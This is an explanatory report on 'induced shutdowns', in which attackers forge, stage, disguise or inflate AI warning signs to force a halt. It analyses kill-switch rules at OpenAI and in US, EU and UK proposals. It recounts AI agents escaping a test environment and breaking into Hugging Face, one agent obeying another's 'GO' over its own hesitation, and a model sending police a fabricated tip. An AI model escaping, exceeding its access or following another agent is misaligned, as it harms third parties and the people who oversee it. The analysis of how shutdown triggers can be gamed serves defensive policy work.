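# Fake AI Warning Signs and Induced Shutdowns as a Form of Attack

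## What is an induced shutdown?

An induced shutdown is a halt of an AI system that an attacker causes by supplying a false or misleading sign of danger. A halt here means any stop, suspension or severe restriction of an AI system in use or in training, whether an authority orders it or the company chooses it. The subject has become practical because lawmakers want the means to halt AI quickly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes a kill switch as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants already use such systems widely. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The act would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to stop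 them.

If a society is prepared to shut down AI systems that appear dangerous, its enemies have a reason to make a safe system look dangerous. There is no confirmed public case of a state faking an AI incident to force a shutdown, so any account of this attack relies on hypothetical cases and real events that resemble parts of it.

### The five steps of the attack

Suppose that late on a Friday, an official at a national AI agency receives what looks like an internal log from a large AI developer. The log shows the company's main model copying itself to servers abroad. The company denies it, but its engineers need two days to search their records, and the official has nobody else to ask. That night she orders the company to suspend the model. Hospitals that use it to sort referrals go back to sorting them by hand, and some banks that use it to screen payments stop making payments. On Sunday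 the engineers prove that the log is a forgery. The model stays off for nine more days because the agency will not lift its order until outside testers have examined it.

The attack has five steps: make a fake warning sign, get it to a trigger holder, outlast the check, cause the halt, and prolong the restart. A warning sign is evidence that people take to show that an AI system is dangerous or out of control. The trigger is the rule or judgement by which such a sign leads to a halt, and the trigger holder is the person, company, agency or automatic system that can start the halt.

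An imperfect forgery can work, because it only has to go undetected for as long as the official is willing to wait. In this case, the official would wait only one evening, and the engineers needed two days to check it.

In July 2026, an AI model made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model had come across the police website during an automated test, so this was not an attack. Police safeguards flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such reports. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the date on the tip. A check can therefore stop a false report long before anyone knows where it came from. But filtering out this tip was easier than judging a plausible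 log about an escaping AI system would be, because discarding one anonymous tip would do little harm even if it were true, while dismissing a true log could do much more.

An alarm does not shut down an AI system by itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward technically, as long as they are inside data centres. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Unless private firms acted voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically require going to court. These findings suggest that an attacker who wants a quick shutdown in the United States would do better to alarm a company that will stop voluntarily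 than a government that would have to compel it.

Much of the damage from an induced shutdown depends on the last step, the restart. Restart time, measured from the start of a halt to the return of normal service, depends on what the operator must show before switching the system back on. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling incidents with deployed AI models, called for extensive testing before a model returned to service, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for any model that had proved capable of catastrophic failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) likewise warned against relaxing containment before responders have neutralised the threat. Both rules make sense after a real emergency, but after a forged one there is no fault to find or threat to neutralise, and the testers have to prove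 that none exists.

Legal rules can lengthen the wait further. In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a proposal under which a state order to shut down a dangerous model would stay in force during the company's appeal, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The proposal, which is not law, is meant to stop companies from using litigation to keep dangerous systems running, but it would also keep a safe system off until the appeal ended, unless the state withdrew the order.

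### Four kinds of sign

A *forged sign* is evidence of an event that never happened, such as the log in the hypothetical case. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a similar problem, in which an invented story about a data breach enters the feeds and automated tools that companies use to track threats. The story can trigger internal investigations and defensive action, and staff then spend their time disproving a breach that didn't happen.

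A *staged sign* is real misbehaviour that an outsider secretly caused. Suppose someone plants hidden instructions in documents that a company's AI agent will read, and the agent then tries to delete a customer's files. The obvious check, looking at the company's own records, helps the attacker because it confirms that the agent did exactly what was reported. Investigators have to find out who provoked the agent. A staged sign is also less clear-cut than a forged one, because an agent that a stranger can steer this way has a serious defect, and some restriction on it may be right.

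With a *disguised sign*, the harm is also real, but human attackers cause it and make it look like the act of an autonomous system. They might, for example, break into a water utility and leave traces that point to a runaway agent. A scenario that O'Brien and colleagues wrote for another purpose shows how hard it would be to identify the culprit in the first hours. Customers of an AI service start to receive answers unrelated to their questions. By five in the morning, the team on duty has concluded that somebody hacked the service, and it shuts the model down with the cause still unknown. Later tests show that the model itself had tampered with the customers' requests. A human intruder could leave a similar trail, and the team would then have to work out that a person was responsible, with the model already off.

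An *inflated sign* is a true but minor finding that someone presents as an emergency. For example, a researcher might report that a model tried to avoid being switched off in one of a thousand runs of an artificial test. A rival government's media outlets could then spread the result as proof that the model is out of control, building pressure for a suspension.

This is the hardest of the four to call an attack. The finding is true, so the dispute is over how much it matters, and competent people disagree about that in good faith. The researcher, the official who acts on the report, and most of those who pass it on may all be sincere. Whether the episode counts as an induced shutdown then depends on whether someone along the chain meant to mislead, and examining the model cannot settle that. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have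 left unclear when a kill switch would be justified. Without an agreed threshold, it is difficult to accuse anyone of exaggerating. Penalizing inflated warnings would also punish honest researchers who turned out to be wrong, and some of them would keep quiet the next time.

### Denial of service by way of a safety rule

The general name for this sort of harm in computer security is denial of service. The attacker makes a service unavailable and need not steal or destroy anything. *Denial of service (DoS)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both blocking authorised access and "the delaying of time-critical operations", where the critical time may be milliseconds or hours. Delay matters here because a six-hour halt can achieve the attacker's aim if a hospital or a payment system needed the model during those hours.

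An induced shutdown belongs to a family of denial-of-service attacks that set off the victim's own protection, whereas the best-known kind flood a website with traffic. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes the simplest member of this family. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE's example is an auction on eBay, which displayed the name of the highest bidder. A rival could get that bidder's account locked in the final minutes, place a higher bid and win. The catalogue rates the likelihood of such attacks as high and the skill they require as low, and it advises designers to consider how a security feature might be turned against the system it protects.

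AI systems have the same weakness on a small scale. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an attacker could make Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for unsafe content, reject over 97% of ordinary user requests.

Both examples concern automatic rules, and the damage reaches particular users. Halting a whole model usually requires a person's decision, which gives the attacker one more obstacle, but such a halt takes far longer to undo than a locked account. Still, large shutdown systems share a design principle with small ones. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off modelled on those in stock markets and power grids, must fail safe, meaning that it should disconnect the system if someone compromises the breaker. This is sound protection against an AI that tampers with its own off switch, but it also lets an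 attacker shut the system down by damaging the breaker.

Three other events can look much like an induced shutdown from outside. In an honest false alarm, a sensor fails or an analyst misreads a log, and nobody intends to deceive. The halt does as much harm, but nobody has timed the error for the worst moment or will adapt it when officials improve their checks. In direct sabotage, the attacker breaks the service, for instance by corrupting its software or cutting its cables, and the operator has something to repair, whereas in an induced shutdown the operator switches off an intact system. In theft of authority, the attacker steals an official's credentials or impersonates her, and sends the order himself. Stronger passwords and signed orders help against that but not against an induced shutdown, where the right person gives a genuine order because she believes the evidence in front of her.

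### False halts and missed emergencies

Every trigger can fail in two ways. A false halt is a halt ordered when no emergency exists, whether because of error or attack. A missed emergency is one in which no halt comes in time. If officials act on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer emergencies but order more false halts, and if they demand stronger evidence, the reverse happens. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it usually takes time, and in a real emergency the halt may then come too late.

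Most of the literature on stopping AI focuses on the risk of missing a real emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* presents the capacity for rapid shutdown as potentially crucial for authorities. False halts are treated mainly as a question of where to set alarm thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues warned that if thresholds are too low, operators will come to treat alerts as noise and automatic systems will withdraw models needlessly. They suggested a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high one for shutdown. Gruetzemacher is more cautious about the most extreme measures, emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for these measures because of the harm a false positive would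 do. He asks instead for verification with extremely high confidence, which he concedes may be unlikely to come quickly.

An attacker makes the trade-off worse than these accounts suggest. A trigger's record with ordinary accidents is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack, because the attacker looks for cases it gets wrong. Besides causing false halts, repeated fakes can lead to a missed emergency, because officials who have twice shut down a model over forged evidence will be slower to act the third time, when the evidence may be real.

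### What a false halt costs

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues cited two withdrawals that had caused little disruption. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that dependence would grow as more users adopted AI models and used them for more sensitive tasks, and that shutting one down could then break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

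By late 2026, the risk of an AI shutdown had become an ordinary business concern. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, since one could disrupt daily work around the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they rely on the same models or infrastructure. In the hypothetical case, a single order affects unrelated hospitals and banks on the same night.

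How much each customer loses depends on whether it has a fallback, meaning another way to do the work. A hospital whose staff still sort some referrals by hand will fall behind for a few days, while a bank that has dismissed its payment reviewers may have to stop making payments. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, either a less capable system or human operators. They also suggested that a partial restriction could leave such customers unaffected.

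Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown when they know that its harm is manageable. Preparing fallbacks therefore makes officials less likely to hesitate in a real emergency, and also leaves an attacker less to gain from a fake alarm.

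## Who can halt AI systems, and on what evidence?

The forged log in the hypothetical case worked because one official could halt a model in a single evening on evidence she could not check. Whether the same attack would work on a real trigger holder depends on the rules that holder follows. The rules that matter most cover who can submit a warning, what evidence is required, what happens if nobody reaches a decision, how quickly the operator can appeal, and who ends the halt.

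By late 2026, OpenAI had such a rule for its own research, and the European Union had a formal procedure for raising an alarm about a model. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed much broader powers.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its monitoring and described the new procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

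OpenAI's procedure starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

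Under this rule, an unresolved warning leads to a halt, so any fake that takes more than half an hour to refute would cause one. The engineers in the hypothetical case needed two days to refute theirs.

The July incident gave OpenAI a reason to err on this side. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that behavior was, and evaluations resumed. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before that breach. But it had improved them using what the investigation uncovered, so they might do less well against something new.

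Only an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring system starts the 30-minute clock. A forged log emailed to the company might alarm someone there, but it would not trigger this rule. An outsider would do better with a staged sign, because the agent would really misbehave and responders could not dismiss the alert as false, however long they investigated.

Responders might also struggle to find out why the agent misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately describe its motives. A dangerous model could therefore look harmless to monitors, and responders could not rely on the written reasoning to reveal an outsider's influence.

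The damage from a false pause would fall mostly on OpenAI. When a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company requires this monitoring during evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. Pausing a training run loses time and computing power but does not take a working system away from a hospital. The company can also undo its own pause without asking a regulator. Its incident plan now has clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, although its public accounts do not specify who these people are or what evidence they need.

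OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the half-hour of human review. Fast shutdowns matter because some agents can break into another company's servers within a day or two. But without human review, an attacker would only have to fool the monitors to trigger a shutdown.

It is unclear whether monitors are ready to trigger automatic shutdowns. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported results from Anthropic, which has concentrated more on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Of 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These figures measure missed attacks, but the rate of false alarms matters just as much for automatic shutdown, especially when someone is trying to cause them.

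### The AI Kill Switch Act

Companies can pause their own systems without any new law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government make them do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft that Lieu posted, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down completely.

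The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
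- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. All four count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

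The bill puts no limit on who may bring evidence of an incident to the Secretary and sets no standard of proof. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but the Secretary could act earlier on a leaked log, a rival's complaint or a tip from a foreign government. She could subpoena documents and open an investigation, but would not have to do either before issuing an order.

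The requirement that an incident has already occurred gives some protection, because an attacker would have to fake an event, and an event leaves records that investigators can check. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the power more broadly. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), he said it would let the government act when a deployed system posed a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the draft's wording, a risk would not be enough for an emergency order.

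A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would be easier to exploit in this respect. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A false warning that a model will copy itself abroad is harder to disprove than a false report that it has already done so, which a company can rebut from its records.

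The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order under the Kill Switch Act. This could stop some attacks, since intelligence agencies are more likely than a technology regulator to recognise a foreign forgery. However, the bill does not require these officials to agree to the order, and it sets no minimum time for the consultation. It also does not require consultation with the developer, which holds most of the relevant records.

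The order would also have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This requirement would limit what an attacker could achieve with an inflated sign, because a minor finding would justify only a minor restriction. The requirement would offer much less protection against a good forgery. If the Secretary believed that a model was copying itself to servers abroad, a complete shutdown would look proportionate. The bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but not for each emergency order.

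### Appealing and ending an order

Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and her silence would count as a refusal.

In the hypothetical case, the official issues her order on Friday night and the engineers expose the forgery on Sunday, so the company could just meet the 48-hour deadline to petition the Secretary. The model could still stay off until the following Friday without anyone in government reading the engineers' proof. If the engineers had needed three days, the company would have missed the deadline. An attacker therefore has reason to make a forgery that takes more than 48 hours to disprove.

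The company could still challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Meanwhile, defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it would have little choice but to comply.

Anadolu Agency reports that the company would shut down the model itself and that Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The company's engineers would therefore see the order before the model was shut down and have a brief chance to object. But they would have to comply "as soon as practicable", and the bill would not require officials to wait for their answer.

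The bill does not specify when an order ends or what the company must show to have it lifted. Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, Homeland Security would have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, but it would not have to verify that the incident had happened. The Secretary would have to explain her determination in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. She could presumably withdraw a mistaken order at any time, but if the order was based on forged evidence, she would have to admit that an attacker had fooled her department.

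### How an attacker could use the bill's wording

The clauses on concealment and on deaths and damage apply only to the AI system's own conduct, but the clause on sabotage has no such limit. If an intruder or a disgruntled employee blocked a command to shut down a model, the incident would fit that clause's wording even though the model had done nothing wrong. The attacker would need a lawful shutdown command to interfere with, and probably access to the company's systems. A court might read the clause more narrowly in light of the bill's purpose, but only after the model had been shut down.

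The loss-of-control clause is easier to meet. A hijacked agent pursues an outsider's goal, which neither the developer nor the operator intended. The clause requires no deaths or damage, so a single hijacked agent could be enough.

The July incident shows how readily an agent can adopt someone else's goal. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. No outsider was involved, but an agent that accepts another agent's permission so easily might also accept an attacker's.

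A lawyer for the developer could argue that humans were using the hijacked agent as a tool, so it was not out of control in the sense Congress meant. The proportionality rule would probably help her more. The Secretary could order the company to suspend one account, which would be a reasonable response to one hijacked agent. The attack would cause serious harm only if officials took that agent as proof that every copy of the model was dangerous.

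The exemption for structured testing helps protect against exaggerated warning signs, because a finding from an artificial test could not justify an order by itself. But it may also exclude the Hugging Face breach, the event that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. If Congress narrows the exemption so that the bill covers such breaches, test results will also become more useful to someone who wants to exaggerate them.

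### The case for and against the bill

Lieu mainly argues that AI systems now act in the world and that no law requires their developers to be able to stop them. He also notes that the government had to use an export law, awkwardly, to shut down two Anthropic models in June. The June shutdown is a serious point in the bill's favour even for someone who worries about fake alarms, because officials who believe they face an emergency will look for some way to act. A written procedure with a consultation, a proportionality rule and a route to court protects a company better than an improvised order under a law meant for something else.

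Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the power to do more harm than good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a cyber intrusion, and much more likely to misuse it or create new problems. He also fears that companies would aim only for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

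Thierer mainly worries about abuse by the government. A deceived official can do the same damage without bad intent, so his objection also applies to induced shutdowns. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it would have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure. The Kill Switch Act is narrower because each order would go to one company, though many institutions may depend on that company's model.

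As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will be in a stronger position to try again, because Democrats won the House in November and elected him chair of their caucus.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a Politico report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her Republican partner. They also described a new House caucus, co-chaired by Moran, that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly. Its members could help expose a fake, but their task is to inform Congress, and neither the Secretary nor a company would have to wait for their findings.

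### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European procedure is much harder to trigger with a fake warning sign. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Their tasks include sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they believe a model poses a systemic risk.

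The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an alert to set out its reasons and a majority of the panel to approve it. An attacker would therefore have to deceive 31 experts, none of whom may work for an AI provider. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives that information. The alert does not itself halt the model, because any restriction would need a further decision.

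These safeguards would make the procedure far too slow for an emergency that unfolds overnight. The regulation attaches no consequence to a missed deadline, so the model stays on if the AI Office fails to decide. The voting may also have a weak point, because the panel's rules must provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. The regulation does not settle whether the panel may approve alerts this way. If so, an attacker would only need to avoid an objection, rather than convince most of the experts.

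In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving a government minister the power to shut down AI systems or entire data centres. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would require the minister to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that an important computer network has been compromised, that the use of an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

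A convincing forgery could meet this test, because a minister can have reasonable grounds for a false belief. The amendment also covers harm through "autonomous or non-autonomous means". Human attackers who used an AI tool to break into a network could therefore trigger a lawful shutdown without pretending that the AI had acted alone. Sobel described the power even more broadly in the House of Commons on 2 June, saying that it would also apply where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

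The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If the government stepped in because it believed an operator was failing to comply, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The amendment sets out no separate appeal against the original order. A data centre would have to complete a review and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. The amendment makes no exception for a false alarm.

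The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not added such powers to the bill.

### The triggers compared

These triggers differ most in what happens when people are unsure. At OpenAI, being unsure is enough to start a halt. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official would have to decide to start one, but it could then last longer if she didn't respond. In the EU, the model keeps running if no one decides to halt it.

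| | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU qualified alert | UK amendment (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send a warning? | OpenAI's own monitoring system | Anyone | A majority of the scientific panel | Anyone |
| What evidence does it need? | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | The Secretary's determination that one of four kinds of incident has occurred | A reasoned alert about a systemic risk | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
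| What happens if nobody decides? | Responders pause the activity after 30 minutes | No halt begins, but silence on a petition leaves an existing order in force | The model stays on | No halt begins |
| How fast is an appeal? | No outside appeal | Petition within 48 hours and a decision within five days; court petition within 60 days, with no deadline for a ruling | No appeal against the alert itself | High Court application against enforcement measures, with no deadline for a ruling |
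| Who ends it? | Staff with authority to approve a restart | No rule; presumably the Secretary or a court | The AI Office closes the alert if it takes no action | The operator may resume after a review and preventive measures; the High Court can cancel enforcement measures |

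## How fast did AI halts and the checks behind them come in 2026?

The US government caused a company to switch off two AI models six weeks before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The government acted about a day after Amazon raised concerns about one of the models, and lifted its restrictions after 18 days. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were probably responsible.

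Both incidents were real, not fabricated. Amazon's researchers had got past one of the model's safeguards, and OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in. But the two cases show how long each step took, from the first warning to the restart, and an induced shutdown would also go through these steps.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

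A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak. On the same day, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute said his team had built one for Fable 5 within hours and made "substantial progress" toward a universal one, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It is unclear whether this finding influenced officials in Washington.

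Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models too.

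According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

A source at Anthropic said the government phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm and required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model.

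This order stopped the service for Americans as well. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled model as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered a Canadian customer in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. He said it barred even Canadian and British employees from research.

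*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, describes how one user's script recorded the cutoff by sending the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 replied just before 9:58 pm and returned an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

The legal form of the order helped the government move quickly. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but need not formally approve such a letter. Fewer people would therefore have had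 a chance to question a forged warning.

Kessler denied that the government had acted on a phone call. He said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, does such evaluations. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so its evaluation may not have started with Amazon's warning.

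### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a report that it believed prompted the order, and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

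Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending their own software normally ask.

Officials considered the flaw much more serious. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Business Recorder reported. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early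 Friday trying to persuade the company to pull it. Another source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's leaders could be reached. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company said that there was no retreat, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that they never refused to fix anything. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can do little to check them.

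It is easier to check how serious Amazon's finding was. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic listed, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

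These results suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. However, the results come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. They also concern Amazon's report, so they do not settle what the other five companies found.

If Anthropic is right, the episode resembles an inflated warning sign, but there is no public evidence that anyone meant to mislead. Amazon had several interests in the outcome, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, and develops its own AI models, but that doesn't establish why Jassy spoke up. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

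The warning also reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic. The company had fought with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos in addition to the 111 that the administration had approved. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

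An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Still, a warning doesn't need to be as convincing when some officials already want to act, and an attacker who followed the news could wait for a moment like this.

### How the suspension ended

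Anthropic published its rebuttal within four hours of receiving the letter, but the restrictions stayed in place for 18 days. In the hypothetical case of the forged log, the engineers could end the argument by proving the escape never happened. Anthropic could not do the same, because the jailbreak was real and the dispute was about how much it mattered.

By Sunday, 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and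 Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

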